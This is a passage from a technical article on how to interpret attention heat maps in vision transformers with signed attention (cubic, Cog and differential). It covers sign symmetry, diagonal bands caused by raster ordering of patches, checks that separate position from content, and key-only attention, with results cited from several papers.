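The model gives the same answer for every image, but every red cell in the head's map is now blue and every blue cell red. Each head can be reversed independently, so a ViT-B with 144 heads has 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2×10⁴³, versions that behave identically and differ only in the colours of their heat maps. Training doesn't favour any of them, because common optimisers such as AdamW update a parameter and its negative symmetrically. Apart from rounding errors, a head that started from the reversed matrices would end up as the reversed head. When the random starting values are symmetric around zero, a head is therefore equally likely to end up with either colouring.

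The same holds for every odd activation, one where f(−s) = −f(s). Cog Attention, tanh and the raw score are all odd. Softmax is not, because reversing the signs of the queries would make the most attended token the least attended. In differential attention, each row sums to 1 − λ, which is positive when λ is below 1, so the signs cannot all be reversed.

Saying that a cubic head "attends negatively to the sky" is therefore meaningless without a statement about the value vectors. But it is meaningful to say that the head gives the sky and the ground opposite signs, because they stay opposite even if the whole head is reversed. Opposite signs within a row let a head contrast two tokens. Opposite signs within a column mean that the head adds a token's content at some places in the image and subtracts it at others. A head whose weights are all negative does neither, and is equivalent to a head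 with positive weights and reversed values.

Colours also cannot be compared between heads, because a red line in one head and a blue line in another may have the same effect on the output. One remedy is a convention, such as choosing the version of each head whose average weight over all images is positive. The choice has to apply to the whole head, because choosing separately for each image or row would erase the relative signs, which are the informative ones.

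### What the Cog Attention experiments found

Lv and colleagues searched language models with Cog Attention for heads that use the sign of the attention weight. They tested the models on a name-identification task, with sentences to complete such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, so it helps to suppress the repeated one. A softmax head has to do this through its value and output matrices, which apply the same transformation to every token it attends to. A Cog head can copy one name and delete the other in a single step by giving them weights of opposite signs.

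Eigenvalue positivity is a measure used to tell copying from deletion. It is the sum of the eigenvalues of a head's combined value and output matrix, divided by the sum of their absolute values. This matrix turns an attended token into the head's contribution. A result near 1 means the matrix mostly reinforces its input, as a copying head would, and a result near −1 means it mostly cancels that input. The two heads compared had positivities of 0.78 and −0.95.

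This number is easy to interpret for a softmax head, because the weights are always positive, but it is incomplete for a Cog head. Flipping the signs of the query and value maps also flips the sign of the combined matrix, so a positivity of 0.78 would become −0.78 while the head kept doing exactly the same thing. You need both the positivity and the sign of the weights to tell whether the head copies a token or deletes it. Two heads are also a small sample of the many in the model.

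In the last layer, nearly all the trained Cog weights had the same sign. If all the scores in a row are positive, the Cog formula is identical to softmax. If they are all negative, it gives the softmax of the absolute scores with a minus sign in front, which reversing the sign of the value map can cancel. The last layer therefore ended up close to ordinary attention, although it could have mixed signs, so any benefit of negative weights must come mainly from other layers.

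Lv and colleagues also trained image generators based on U-ViT, a vision transformer that produces pictures by removing noise step by step, and got better scores with Cog Attention than with softmax. But Cog Attention both allows negative weights and gives large absolute weights to strongly negative attention scores. A control with the same absolute weights but no minus signs would separate the two effects.

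A later version of the paper also argues that negative weights keep the content of early tokens from being squashed together in later positions. That argument relies on the one-way order of text, so it doesn't directly apply to images.

### Negative scores in differential attention

Kong and colleagues found that, except in the lowest layers of the language model they had trained, differential attention had fewer weights near zero than softmax attention did. Its absolute weights were also often more evenly spread, and the relative size of its negative weights generally grew in the higher layers. The model therefore subtracted many irrelevant tokens instead of simply ignoring them. This is closer to the reverse of what many researchers believe, which is that differential attention succeeds through sparsity, because the subtraction cancels noise and pushes the weights of irrelevant tokens towards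 zero.

The two maps inside each head help explain this. Kong and colleagues found that they were very similar overall but matched less well on the 5% of tokens with the highest weights. Subtracting one from the other therefore cancels much of the shared background and makes the important tokens stand out. In selected examples from the name-identification task, the irrelevant name received a negative weight where softmax gave it a high positive one. These examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it determines the answer.

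Kong and colleagues also observed that the absolute weights in differential attention often resemble ordinary softmax weights. This led them to develop DEX, which adds a form of subtraction to existing language models but keeps their softmax attention, so all the attention weights remain positive. In selected heads, DEX applies a learned transformation to the head's output and subtracts the result from that output. In a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama, DEX raised the average score on 11 tests from 60.2% to 64.2%, while the best of the other training methods on the same data reached 61.9%. Two of the tests account for about 3.7 of the 4 points, so the gain is narrower than the average suggests, but it shows that a model can benefit from subtraction without negative attention weights. When a model with signed attention outperforms a softmax model, negative weights may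 therefore be only one of several ways to get the same benefit.

Subtraction can also have a cost. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied how differential attention responds to adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a model fail. Let g_1 and g_2 be the gradients of the two softmax maps with respect to such a change, and θ the angle between them. The gradient of the difference then has the squared length

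‖g_1‖² + λ²‖g_2‖² − 2λ ‖g_1‖ ‖g_2‖ cos θ.

Subtracting one map from the other cancels part of the response if both maps respond in the same direction, and adds the responses together if they respond in opposite directions. With gradients of length 1 and λ = 0.8, the combined gradient has length 0.2 in the first case, 1.8 in the second, and 1.28 when the gradients are at right angles. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training pushes the maps towards opposite responses, the harmful case, because the subtraction sharpens the focus most when one map rises where the other falls. They found opposed gradients in most of their measurements on single-layer models.

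The attacks broadly confirmed the prediction for shallow models. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes, single-layer vision transformers with differential attention were easier to fool than those with softmax. When the attacks could change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, they succeeded 41% of the time when λ started at 0.5, 85% at the default of 0.8, and 42% at 0.95. More subtraction therefore did not always make the models easier to fool.

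Attacks using the same small changes succeeded less often on differential models with more layers, and the deeper models were harder to fool than their softmax counterparts. The proposed explanation is that each layer cancels some of the disturbance that both maps share. When the limit on the changes was four times as high, both kinds of model failed most of the time. Among large pretrained models, DiffCLIP was more vulnerable than CLIP on one collection of photographs, but the two were nearly equal on ImageNet.

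The effect arises from the interaction of two maps, whereas cubic attention has only one. It can occur even where the final weights are all positive, so these results don't show that negative weights as such are fragile.

If every value vector shifts by at most ε while the weights stay fixed, a head's output shifts by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in the row. This sum is 1 under both softmax and Cog Attention, and at most 1 + λ in differential attention before rescaling. In cubic attention the sum has no limit, because the weights are not normalised rather than because some are negative. In the example with scores of 2, 0.5 and −2, however, it is only 1.15.

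### A model retrained without negative weights

Forbidding negative weights and retraining the model is a more direct way to find out what they contribute. Zexer and Azencot (2026) did this in *XCTFormer* with a transformer for time series, such as temperature or electricity records. Their model first shifts all scores so that none is negative, then multiplies each by a learned number and divides by the sum of the absolute values in the row. Each pair of positions has its own learned number, which is the same for every input. The sign of a weight is therefore fixed after training, whereas in cubic attention it can change with the content.

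In the restricted version, Zexer and Azencot set all negative weights to zero and retrained the model with the same settings. The model therefore ignores value vectors that it would otherwise subtract.

| Task and measure | Negative weights allowed | Negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.331 |
| Filling in missing values, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.044 |
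| Detecting anomalies, F-score (higher is better) | 87.6 | 85.2 |

Allowing negative weights improved the results by about 1.3% on average across the tasks. Most of that improvement comes from anomaly detection, where the model found 83.7% of the anomalies with negative weights and 79.5% without them, at the same precision.

Zexer and Azencot call the gain consistent but modest, and even this may overstate it. When they trained the full model with five random seeds, the standard deviation between seeds was 3.1 points for the F-score and 0.003 for the forecasting error, each at least as large as the effect of removing the negative weights. These figures are averages of the standard deviations on individual datasets, and a score averaged over several datasets should vary less. Still, one would want to see the restricted model trained with several seeds too before relying on the 1.3%.

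By comparison, replacing the whole activation with softmax made the results 9.7% worse. This figure and the earlier one aren't strictly additive, but they suggest that most of the advantage over softmax came from something other than negative weights.

The learned numbers start scattered around zero, so about half of the weights are negative before training. The distribution looked much the same after training. A large share of negative weights in a trained model is therefore poor evidence that the model depends on them, since many may be left over from the starting values.

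### Does the sign matter for allocation?

Saratchandran and colleagues inferred from the bands in layer 2, head 8 that the sign is not critical to how the head allocates attention. This is reasonable if "allocation" means which tokens influence the output and how strongly. For given value vectors, the absolute weight determines that influence, and a pattern in the absolute weights is just as real when the signs are mixed. The overall sign of a cubic head is also irrelevant, because the value map can absorb it. Kong and colleagues found that absolute differential weights resemble softmax weights, which also supports this view, though their finding is for language models.

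The signs can still affect the output. For example, take two heads in which every patch attends to the 14 patches of its own image row, each with an absolute weight of 0.05. The first head's weights are all positive, while the second's are positive for the seven patches on the left and negative for the seven on the right. In both heads, one entry of the value vector is 1 for a bright patch and 0 for a dark one.

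| Image row | Output of the first head | Output of the second head |
|---|---|---|
| All bright | 0.70 | 0 |
| Only the left half bright | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Only the right half bright | 0.35 | −0.35 |

The first head averages the brightness of the row, and the second compares the row's two sides to find which is brighter. Maps of their absolute weights would be identical, showing that tokens attend to their own row but not whether the head averages or compares.

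Classification accuracy doesn't show whether a network depends on its negative weights. In the later version of the paper, Saratchandran and colleagues compared softmax with the scaled cube in four vision architectures, including ViT-B, and accuracy on ImageNet never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. A network can evidently reach about the same accuracy with or without negative weights. But two equally accurate networks may compute their outputs differently, and one that learned to use negative weights could still depend on them.

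The theory behind the cube also doesn't distinguish signed from unsigned weights, because the Frobenius norm is the same for s³ and |s|³. Training a ViT-B with |s|³/14 would remove only the signs and keep the relation between the size of a score and the size of its weight. Setting negative scores to zero before cubing would test a different change, because tokens that the head could otherwise subtract would contribute nothing. The published comparison with the square is less informative, because the square removes the signs and also favours strong scores less sharply.

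Such experiments would show whether a network needs negative weights to learn, but not whether layer 2, head 8 relies on the ones it has. The head's averaged map contains both signs, so reversing every sign in the head would still leave both colours in the map, and at least some of the relative signs could carry information. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the signs in the trained network and measuring the effect on its output.

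## Diagonal bands: which patches a head connects

Saratchandran and colleagues interpret the bands in layer 2, head 8 as attention within an image row. A heat map lists the patches in a single sequence, so a horizontal connection in the image may not look horizontal on the map. The 14×14 grid determines what pattern each kind of connection makes, and so which interpretations fit the bands.

### How the grid appears on the map

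Take a query patch and a key patch that lies a rows below it and b columns to its right, with negative numbers for patches above or to the left. In raster order, the key's index minus the query's index is

d = 14a + b.

All cells with the same offset d lie on one line parallel to the main diagonal, to its right if d is positive and to its left if d is negative.

If every patch attends to every patch in its image row, queries 0 to 13 all attend to keys 0 to 13 and fill a square in the top left corner of the map. The next row of patches fills the square from 14 to 27, and so on, producing 14 solid blocks that touch at their corners along the main diagonal.

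If every patch attends to its whole column, b is 0 and a runs from −13 to 13, which gives 27 thin stripes, 14 cells apart. The stripes have no gaps, because adding 14 to an index always leads to the patch directly below. The main diagonal has 196 cells, the stripes next to it have 182 each, and the outermost two have 14 each.

A head that connects each patch with the 3×3 neighbourhood around it uses nine offsets: −15, −14 and −13 for the row above, −1, 0 and 1 for its own row, and 13, 14 and 15 for the row below. The map shows nine diagonals in three groups.

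A head can also connect each patch with a single neighbour in a fixed direction, which gives one diagonal. Connecting each patch with the one below it gives an unbroken line at offset 14. The line for the patch to the right, at offset 1, has gaps because patches in the last column have no right-hand neighbour. For example, patch 13 ends the top row, so the cell for query 13 and key 14 is empty even though it lies on the line. Every fixed offset with a horizontal part leaves such gaps.

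| Each patch attends to | Pattern on the heat map | Cells used |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole row | 14 solid blocks along the main diagonal | 2,744 |
| Its whole column | 27 unbroken stripes, 14 cells apart | 2,744 |
| Its 3×3 neighbourhood | Nine diagonals in three groups | 1,600 |
| The patch below | One unbroken diagonal | 182 |
| The patch to the right | One diagonal with 13 gaps | 182 |
| Its mirror image in the same row | 14 short lines at right angles to the main diagonal | 196 |

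A class token at the front of the sequence raises both indices by 1, which shifts the pattern by one cell along each axis but leaves the offsets unchanged.

### Fourteen blocks or fourteen stripes

Saratchandran and colleagues describe "14 bands about the diagonal". That number fits same-row attention, which produces 14 blocks. It also fits same-column attention if we count only the main diagonal and the stripes on one side of it.

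The rest of the phrase doesn't settle whether the bands are blocks or stripes. "About the diagonal" can mean centred on it, like the blocks, or spread on either side of it, like the stripes. "Band" is a more natural word for a long stripe than for a square, but it could also describe a chain of blocks. If the bands are stripes, the head connects patches in the same column, and the published interpretation has the wrong axis.

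The same-row claim is therefore possible but not established. Saratchandran and colleagues report similar patterns in the model with a fixed scale, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one training run, but the same ambiguity applies there. They also say that attention within a row is enough to classify images effectively. One map can't show that, because the model has 143 other heads.

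### Two checks

The simplest check is to renumber the patches column by column, so that the patch in row r and column c gets the index 14c + r. Patch 47, in row 3 and column 5, becomes patch 73. Its right-hand neighbour moves from 48 to 87, and the patch below it moves from 61 to 74. Reordering the rows and columns of the attention matrix in this way changes no weights, but same-row attention now gives stripes and same-column attention gives blocks. A 3×3 neighbourhood looks the same in both orders.

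Renumbering also reveals connections that follow the sequence rather than the image. Suppose a head connects each patch with the next one in raster order, even when the next patch starts a new row, as with patches 13 and 14. The original map then shows an unbroken diagonal at offset 1. After renumbering, the pairs of right-hand neighbours lie on a line at offset 14, while the 13 pairs that link the end of one row to the start of the next form a short line in the bottom left corner.

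The other check is to compute, for each image, the sum of the squared weights of all same-row pairs divided by the sum of all squared weights. Squaring prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. Same-row pairs make up 2,744 of the 38,416 cells, so a head with uniform weights would score 7.1%.

The result means little without the corresponding share for columns, as these idealised heads with equal weights show.

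| Each patch attends to | Same-row share | Same-column share |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Its whole row | 100% | 7.1% |
| Its whole column | 7.1% | 100% |
| Its 3×3 neighbourhood | 35% | 35% |
| Only itself | 100% | 100% |
| Patches up to 7 places away in the sequence | 74.8% | 6.8% |

A head in which each patch attends only to itself gets a perfect same-row score, so the main diagonal is best left out. Excluding it lowers the uniform baseline to 6.7%.

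The weights of the last head in the table depend only on how close two patches are in raster order, yet three quarters of its squared weight falls on same-row pairs. Comparing cells with the same offset can distinguish it from a same-row head. The diagonal at offset 7 has 189 cells. In 98 of them, the key is in the query's own row, seven columns to the right. In the other 91, it is in the next row, seven columns to the left. For example, patches 3 and 10 share a row, but patches 10 and 17 don't. A same-row head has large weights in the 98 cells and small ones in the 91, whereas a head that depends only on raster order has similar weights in both groups.

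In cubic attention, a squared weight is proportional to the sixth power of the score. Doubling a score multiplies its contribution by 64, so a few strong pairs can determine the result. Absolute weights are less sensitive to extremes, so the measurement is worth repeating with them.

### Diagonals in other vision transformers

Both interpretations have precedents in softmax models. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) catalogued the attention patterns in a pretrained ViT with 144 heads and a 14×14 grid of patches, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept only the strongest attention weights for each head and image, such as the top 1%, to produce black-and-white maps. They then trained a neural network to compress the maps and grouped those with similar compressed versions.

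They identified 13 patterns, which combine four basic forms: diagonal, horizontal, vertical and block. In the second layer, separate heads attend to the patch to the right, below, to the left and above. Four heads in the third layer do much the same. In the middle layers, some heads attend to several patches above or below, which produces some of the stripes of same-column attention. Other patterns connect a patch with several patches before or after it in the same row, or with the patch at the mirrored position on the other side of the row.

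The catalogue also describes a separate "block" pattern, in which patches in one region of the image, such as those showing a cat's face and body, attend to each other. The block's position on the map changes with the image.

The threshold preserves thin patterns better than wide ones. One percent of the map is 384 cells, enough for all 182 cells of a single fixed-neighbour diagonal but only a seventh of the 2,744 cells of full same-row attention. A head that attends evenly across the whole row could therefore look patchy. For signed attention, the threshold would have to apply to absolute weights, or it would discard every negative one.

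Li and colleagues also describe a head in which each patch attends to the patch below it, and the patches in the bottom row attend to the class token. Attention moves content from the key to the query, so in this head content moves up the image, and the bottom row receives content from the class token. They conclude the opposite, that information passes down the image row by row until it reaches the class token.

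A simpler explanation is that softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1, so when a patch lacks the usual neighbour, its weight must go elsewhere. In a cubic head, all of that patch's weights can be close to zero, so the diagonals may have gaps without a matching bright spot in the class token's column.

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues found heads that attend to a fixed neighbour, which they call offset-local heads, in six ViT-B/16 models. Two of the models learned from labels or captions, two from matching different versions of the same image, and two from reconstructing hidden parts of images. They also found heads that attend almost entirely to the patch itself, heads that attend to a soft neighbourhood around it, and axial heads, which attend along a row, a column or both.

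Their method gives a further check on the bands. They shifted each patch's attention map to put the query patch in the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. On a 14×14 grid, displacements run from −13 to 13 along each axis, so the averaged map has 27×27 cells. A same-row head appears as a horizontal line through the centre, a same-column head as a vertical line, and an offset-local head as a spot to one side. The diagonal at offset 7 splits into two spots, one for the same row and one for the next.

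The central cell of a re-centred map averages 196 pairs per image, while each corner averages only one. The map can also hide differences between patches. If half the patches attend to the left and the other half to the right, it shows two spots, just as it would if every patch attended to both sides. Signed weights need two maps, one of the mean and one of the mean absolute value.

Measures of distance can't replace these checks. Walmer and colleagues calculate a head's average attention distance, and Li and colleagues measure the average weight at each number of steps from the query. Both methods distinguish local heads from global ones, but they give the same results for a same-row head and a same-column head with equal weights.

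Walmer and colleagues argue that vision transformers need offset-local heads because recognising an object often requires knowing that one feature is to the left of another, which a symmetrical neighbourhood can't convey. All six models have such heads, which shows that training readily produces them, but testing whether the models need them would require training one that can't form them. Li and colleagues found that removing a head that attends to the patch above considerably changed that layer's output but barely changed the final predictions. They suggest that a similar head in the next layer makes up for the loss.

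### Heads built to act like convolutions

A head that attends to one fixed neighbour performs part of a convolution, the basic operation of older image networks called CNNs. A 3×3 convolution multiplies each patch and its eight neighbours by nine numbers, called a filter, and adds the results. When the convolution is written as a matrix in raster order, its nonzero entries lie on nine diagonals, one for each position in the 3×3 neighbourhood, and each diagonal holds one number from the filter. Nine heads can supply these diagonals, one each.

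d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, used this connection to measure how much a trained head relies on position. In the first 10 of their model's 12 layers, each head mixes two softmax maps:

a_ij = (1 − g) · content_ij + g · position_ij.

The content map comes from queries and keys as usual. The position map depends only on the displacement δ from the query to the key, with weights proportional to exp(−α‖δ − Δ‖²). The weight peaks at displacement Δ, and α controls how narrowly it is concentrated there. With α = 1, a patch one step from the peak gets 37% of the peak weight. On a heat map, this gives one bright diagonal with fainter ones beside it.

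Each head has a learned gate g between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.73. In a model with nine heads per layer, the average gate fell in all 10 layers during training. It reached about 0 in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 kept high values. A smaller model used the position map up to layer 4 and a larger one up to layer 6. Positional bands are therefore more plausible in layer 2 than in layer 12, at least in softmax models.

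ConViT's gate measures only how much a head uses its position map. A head with a gate near 0 may still respond to position through its content map, because ConViT also adds ordinary position embeddings to its tokens.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also froze the attention in the first 10 layers at its starting values and trained the rest of the network. With the convolution-like starting point, the model reached 78.6% on ImageNet, against 79.1% for a standard transformer with fully trained attention. With a random starting point, it reached only 73.7%. When they trained on a tenth of the data, the frozen convolution-like model did better than the standard one, at 54.3% against 47.8%. Fixed diagonals can evidently do much of the work of learned attention in early and middle layers, although in this experiment they made up only half of each head's weights.

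Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, obtained similar diagonals without changing the architecture. Before training, they adjusted each head's query and key matrices until the attention map resembled a convolution, which took about five seconds. They used position encodings in place of the tokens because the model had not yet seen any images.

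Softmax limited which convolutions Zheng and colleagues could imitate. Useful filters usually contain both positive and negative numbers, but softmax weights are never negative. Positive filters with several different entries are possible in principle, but they consider these too complicated for softmax to reproduce well, partly because softmax attention tends to select a single feature. They therefore gave each head an impulse filter, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each head starts with one diagonal.

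A whole layer can still subtract one neighbour from another, because its output matrix mixes the heads. Zheng and colleagues show, for a simplified network, that learned mixing of this kind can produce any filter of a given size if there are enough different impulse filters and enough copies of each. A 3×3 filter needs nine different impulse filters, but their smallest ViT has only three heads per layer.

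They tested the idea on ConvMixer, a convolutional network, by fixing its 3×3 filters and training only the mixing. On CIFAR-10, impulse filters reached 90.7% accuracy, the same as random filters and close to the 91.8% of fully trained ones. Filters that gave all nine positions equal weight reached only 81.7%. This supports the argument that direction matters, because averaging a neighbourhood discards information that fixed offsets preserve.

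Initializing attention to resemble convolution helped vision transformers most when training data was scarce. With 3×3 impulse filters, ViT-Tiny's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 73.4% to 74.2% on the much larger ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a somewhat larger ViT with six heads rose from 66.8% to 76.0%.

A signed head could form an edge-like filter on its own. Suppose each patch gives its right-hand neighbour a weight of +0.5 and its left-hand neighbour −0.5. The head's output is then half the difference between the two value vectors. It is zero where the image is uniform and large where the left and right sides differ, as at a vertical edge. Cubic attention with a factor of 1/14 produces these weights from scores of about 1.9 and −1.9.

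This head's heat map would have a red line just to the right of the main diagonal and a blue line just to the left, both with gaps at the ends of image rows. The colors could be swapped, but the two lines always have opposite signs. Such a pair of lines would be much better evidence that a head uses negative weights for contrast than a scatter of red and blue cells.

We can't tell from a diagonal in a trained model whether it was there when training started. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of building a pattern into attention. The pattern drifted away during training when they set it through the query and key matrices, as Zheng and colleagues did, but it largely remained when they added a learned table of numbers, called a mask, directly to the scores.

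| Data set | Standard start | Impulse filters through queries and keys | Impulse filters through a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet100 (100 classes from ImageNet) | 83.5% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

Ma and colleagues ran these tests with ViT-Tiny and three random seeds. The mask's higher accuracy suggests that lasting diagonals are useful for images, not just a convenient starting point.

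The mask would not work unchanged in cubic attention. It suppresses a connection by adding a large negative number to the score, which brings a softmax weight close to zero. Cubic attention would turn the same number into a large negative weight. For instance, adding −5 to a score of 0 gives a weight of −125/14, or about −8.9. A cubic model would need a mask that multiplies the weights.

### Position or content

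Even if the bands turn out to be same-row blocks, the head may be matching patches by appearance rather than by row. Patches in the same row often look alike, because many photographs have horizontal layers such as sky, sea and sand. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found some heads in a vision transformer that group patches by hue and others that group them by brightness. Either kind of head would connect patches within a layer of sky without using their positions.

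Suppose every image consists of two horizontal layers, and a head connects patches in the same layer. The boundary is equally likely to fall in any of the 13 gaps between the 14 rows of patches. Two patches in the same row are then always connected, and two patches in neighbouring rows are connected in 12 of 13 images on average, or 92%. The map averaged over images has 14 blocks along the diagonal, but the blocks next to them are almost as bright. Sharp, isolated blocks would therefore be better evidence that a head uses position than blocks that fade gradually.

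Rotating the images by 90 degrees, so that the layers run vertically, directly tests whether the head responds to colour or position. Its blocks should turn into stripes if it responds to colour and stay as they are if it responds to position.

Li and colleagues separated the two cases by checking how consistent a head's maps were across images. When they arranged all the heads by similarity, a diagonal head's maps from different images formed their own tight cluster, while the maps of heads with vertical or block patterns were scattered. They call the diagonal heads content-agnostic and the others content-relevant, and found the content-agnostic heads mostly in lower layers.

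*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits the scores themselves. It first divides every token into three parts. The first is the average token over all images and positions. The second, the positional part, is the average token at a given grid position minus that overall average. The third, the content part, is the remainder, which varies from image to image and averages zero at every position.

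Leaving aside the overall average, write p for the positional part, c for the content part, and W for the product of the query and key matrices. The score between tokens i and j, before scaling, is then a sum of four terms:

p_i W p_j + p_i W c_j + c_i W p_j + c_i W c_j.

The position–position term is the same for every image, so it can produce a fixed diagonal band. The two mixed terms average out over many images because the content part averages zero. The content–content term doesn't necessarily average out, since nearby patches tend to look alike. A band in the averaged map can therefore come from position, similar content, or both.

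The second stage of the method identifies which directions in the tokens make them interact. It applies singular value decomposition to W, which splits the matrix into 64 independent modes per head. Each mode has a strength and pairs one direction in the query token with one in the key token. A mode contributes to the score when the query token aligns with the first direction and the key token with the second. Measuring how strongly the positional and content parts align with these directions shows what kind of information each mode uses.

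The method was applied to two models, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 5,000 ImageNet images. The models were a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images and DINOv2, which was trained without labels and divides each image into a 16×16 grid. In both, content–content interactions accounted for most of the energy, a measure based on the squared contributions to the scores. Content–position interactions came next, and accounted for more of the energy in DINOv2 than in the supervised model.

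Content dominates overall, but some heads specialise in position–position interactions, and many individual modes are almost purely positional. Examples from DINOv2 include left-to-right sweeps, top-to-bottom gradients and wave-like patterns. Positional heads are therefore less typical, but layer 2, head 8 could still be one of them.

The positional parts kept the two-dimensional layout of the grid in all layers of DINOv2, but in the supervised ViT they collapsed almost to a single line by layer 5. A model whose positional parts vary along only one direction has difficulty distinguishing rows from columns, but the collapse was not yet complete at layer 2. Whether a model with cubic attention goes through the same change is unknown.

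The method separates position from content imperfectly. If the top of a photograph usually shows sky, the average token there contains features of sky, which the method counts as position. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict each patch's location from the content part, and it did no better than chance. But this result is close to guaranteed, because the content part has the same average at every location and a linear classifier of this kind relies on differences between those averages. It would miss other traces of position, such as greater variation near the centre.

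The formula also omits the biases in the query and key maps. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) examines these terms in a small vision transformer with one layer and four heads. The term that combines both tokens accounted for 76% to 91% of the variation in the class token's scores. The query bias made the scores change steadily from left to right across the image. Omitting this effect matters little here because it is the same for every query and so can't create a diagonal band.

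Applying the decomposition to a cubic head requires one more step, because it describes the scores and the published map shows averaged weights. Suppose position adds a constant m to the score in a particular cell, while content adds a variation that is symmetrical around zero and has standard deviation σ. The average of the cubed score is

m³ + 3mσ².

With m = 0.5 and σ = 1, this is 1.625, compared with 0.125 if content added nothing. Dividing by 14 gives an average weight of 0.116 instead of 0.009. Variation in content makes the positional band 13 times as strong in the averaged map because it often lifts the score out of the range where the cube is almost flat. Position accounts for only 20% of the average squared score in the same cell, so a cubic head can show clear positional bands in the averaged map while responding mainly to content on each image.

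## Vertical lines: attention that depends only on the key

Each column of a heat map shows how much weight the queries give to one key, so a vertical line means that most queries give that key about the same weight. Saratchandran and colleagues concluded from the lines in layer 12, head 6, that attention in this head depends only on the position of the key. This requires a key's weight to be the same for every query and to depend on the key's position rather than its content. They also claimed that keys with low indices matter most for classification. This claim is about the prediction, so it needs separate evidence.

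### One summary for every token

If the query doesn't matter, each key j has a single weight u_j that applies to all queries. The head's output for token i is then

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j = Σ_j u_j v_j.

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so every token receives the same weighted summary of the image. The head has only 196 different weights instead of 38,416, and we can arrange them in a 14×14 grid and lay them over the image. If the head gives high weights to an object three patches wide and four patches high, the heat map shows four groups of three vertical lines, each group starting 14 columns after the previous one.

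With cubic attention, the summary can also be a comparison. For example, if u_j is positive for the top half of the image and negative for the bottom half, every token can receive the difference in brightness between the two halves.

The layer adds this same vector to every token, so the differences between tokens don't change, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* points out. A broadcast therefore can't make one patch stand out from its neighbours, but later steps can combine the shared information with what each token already contains.

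### Splitting a score into four terms

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it normally depends on both. Yin, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks*, separated out the part that depends only on the key. Take the 196 queries and keys that a head computes for one image, and call their means q̄ and k̄. Splitting every query and key into its mean and its deviation from the mean gives

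8 s_ij = q̄·k̄ + (q_i − q̄)·k̄ + q̄·(k_j − k̄) + (q_i − q̄)·(k_j − k̄).

After dividing by 8, we can write this as

s_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij,

where μ is a constant, α_i is a row term that depends only on the query, β_j is a column term that depends only on the key, and γ_ij is an interaction that depends on both. The terms are easy to compute from the scores alone. The constant is the mean of all the scores, the row term is the row's mean minus the constant, the column term is the column's mean minus the constant, and the interaction is the remainder.

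Yin and colleagues group the terms slightly differently, and their printed formula adds q̄·k̄ at the end instead of subtracting it. The error doesn't affect their results, because the constant has no effect under softmax, but applying the formula to a cubic head would give the wrong weights.

This split uses averages over the tokens of a single image, while the split into position and content uses averages over many images. A column term here can come from a key's position, its content or both. The term is large when the queries have a lot in common. One source of this similarity is the query bias, which the head adds identically to every query.

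Softmax cancels μ and α_i, because both are the same for every key in a row, whereas the cube keeps all four terms. Kim states in *When Does Polynomial Attention Concentrate?* that among continuous functions that apply the same positive function to each score and then normalise the row, only softmax cancels μ and α_i.

| Term | Depends on | Effect on a softmax map | Effect on a cubic map |
|---|---|---|---|
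| Constant | Neither | None | An even tint |
| Row term | Query | None | Horizontal stripes |
| Column term | Key | Vertical lines | Vertical lines |
| Interaction | Both | Everything else | Everything else |

A cubic map can have horizontal stripes because its rows have no fixed sum. If a query has a large row term and the other terms are small, it gives all keys similar weights, and its output is a multiple of the average value vector. In a softmax map, every row has a mean of 1/196, so no query can give more total weight than another.

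Cubing also mixes the terms. The table shows this for two keys, A and B, with column terms of 1 and −1 and with the constant and the interaction set to zero. It gives their cubic weights, including the factor 1/14, for three queries with different row terms.

| Row term | Scores for A and B | Cubic weights for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.571 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 0.071 and −0.071 |
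| −1 | 0 and −2 | 0 and −0.571 |

One query gives A a positive weight and B a weight of zero, while another gives A zero and B a negative weight. Softmax over the same two keys would give all three queries the weights 0.881 and 0.119. A softmax head is therefore key-only whenever the interaction is zero, but a cubic head also needs row terms that are small or equal. So unbroken vertical lines in a single image's map are stronger evidence of key-only attention in a cubic head than in a softmax head.

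### How the cube magnifies small differences

A modest interaction can change cubic weights a lot. Suppose a key has a column term of 1, and the interaction is +0.2 for half of the queries and −0.2 for the other half, with no constant or row terms. The scores are 1.2 and 0.8, and their cubes are 1.728 and 0.512, so the key's weight is more than three times as large for the first half of the queries as for the second. With softmax, the ratio would be only about 1.5 if the row totals were equal.

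For a key with a column term of 0 and the same interaction, the cubed scores are 0.008 and −0.008. The interaction is equally strong for both keys, but it changes the weight 76 times as much in the column with the line. A map with a few strong lines on a white background can therefore make it seem, wrongly, that queries have no influence, because their influence is concentrated inside the lines.

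### How much of a map the columns explain

Instead of judging the lines by eye, we can calculate how much of the matrix they account for. Write ū_j for the mean weight in column j over all N queries. The share of the squared weights that the column means explain is

K = N Σ_j ū_j² / Σ_ij a_ij².

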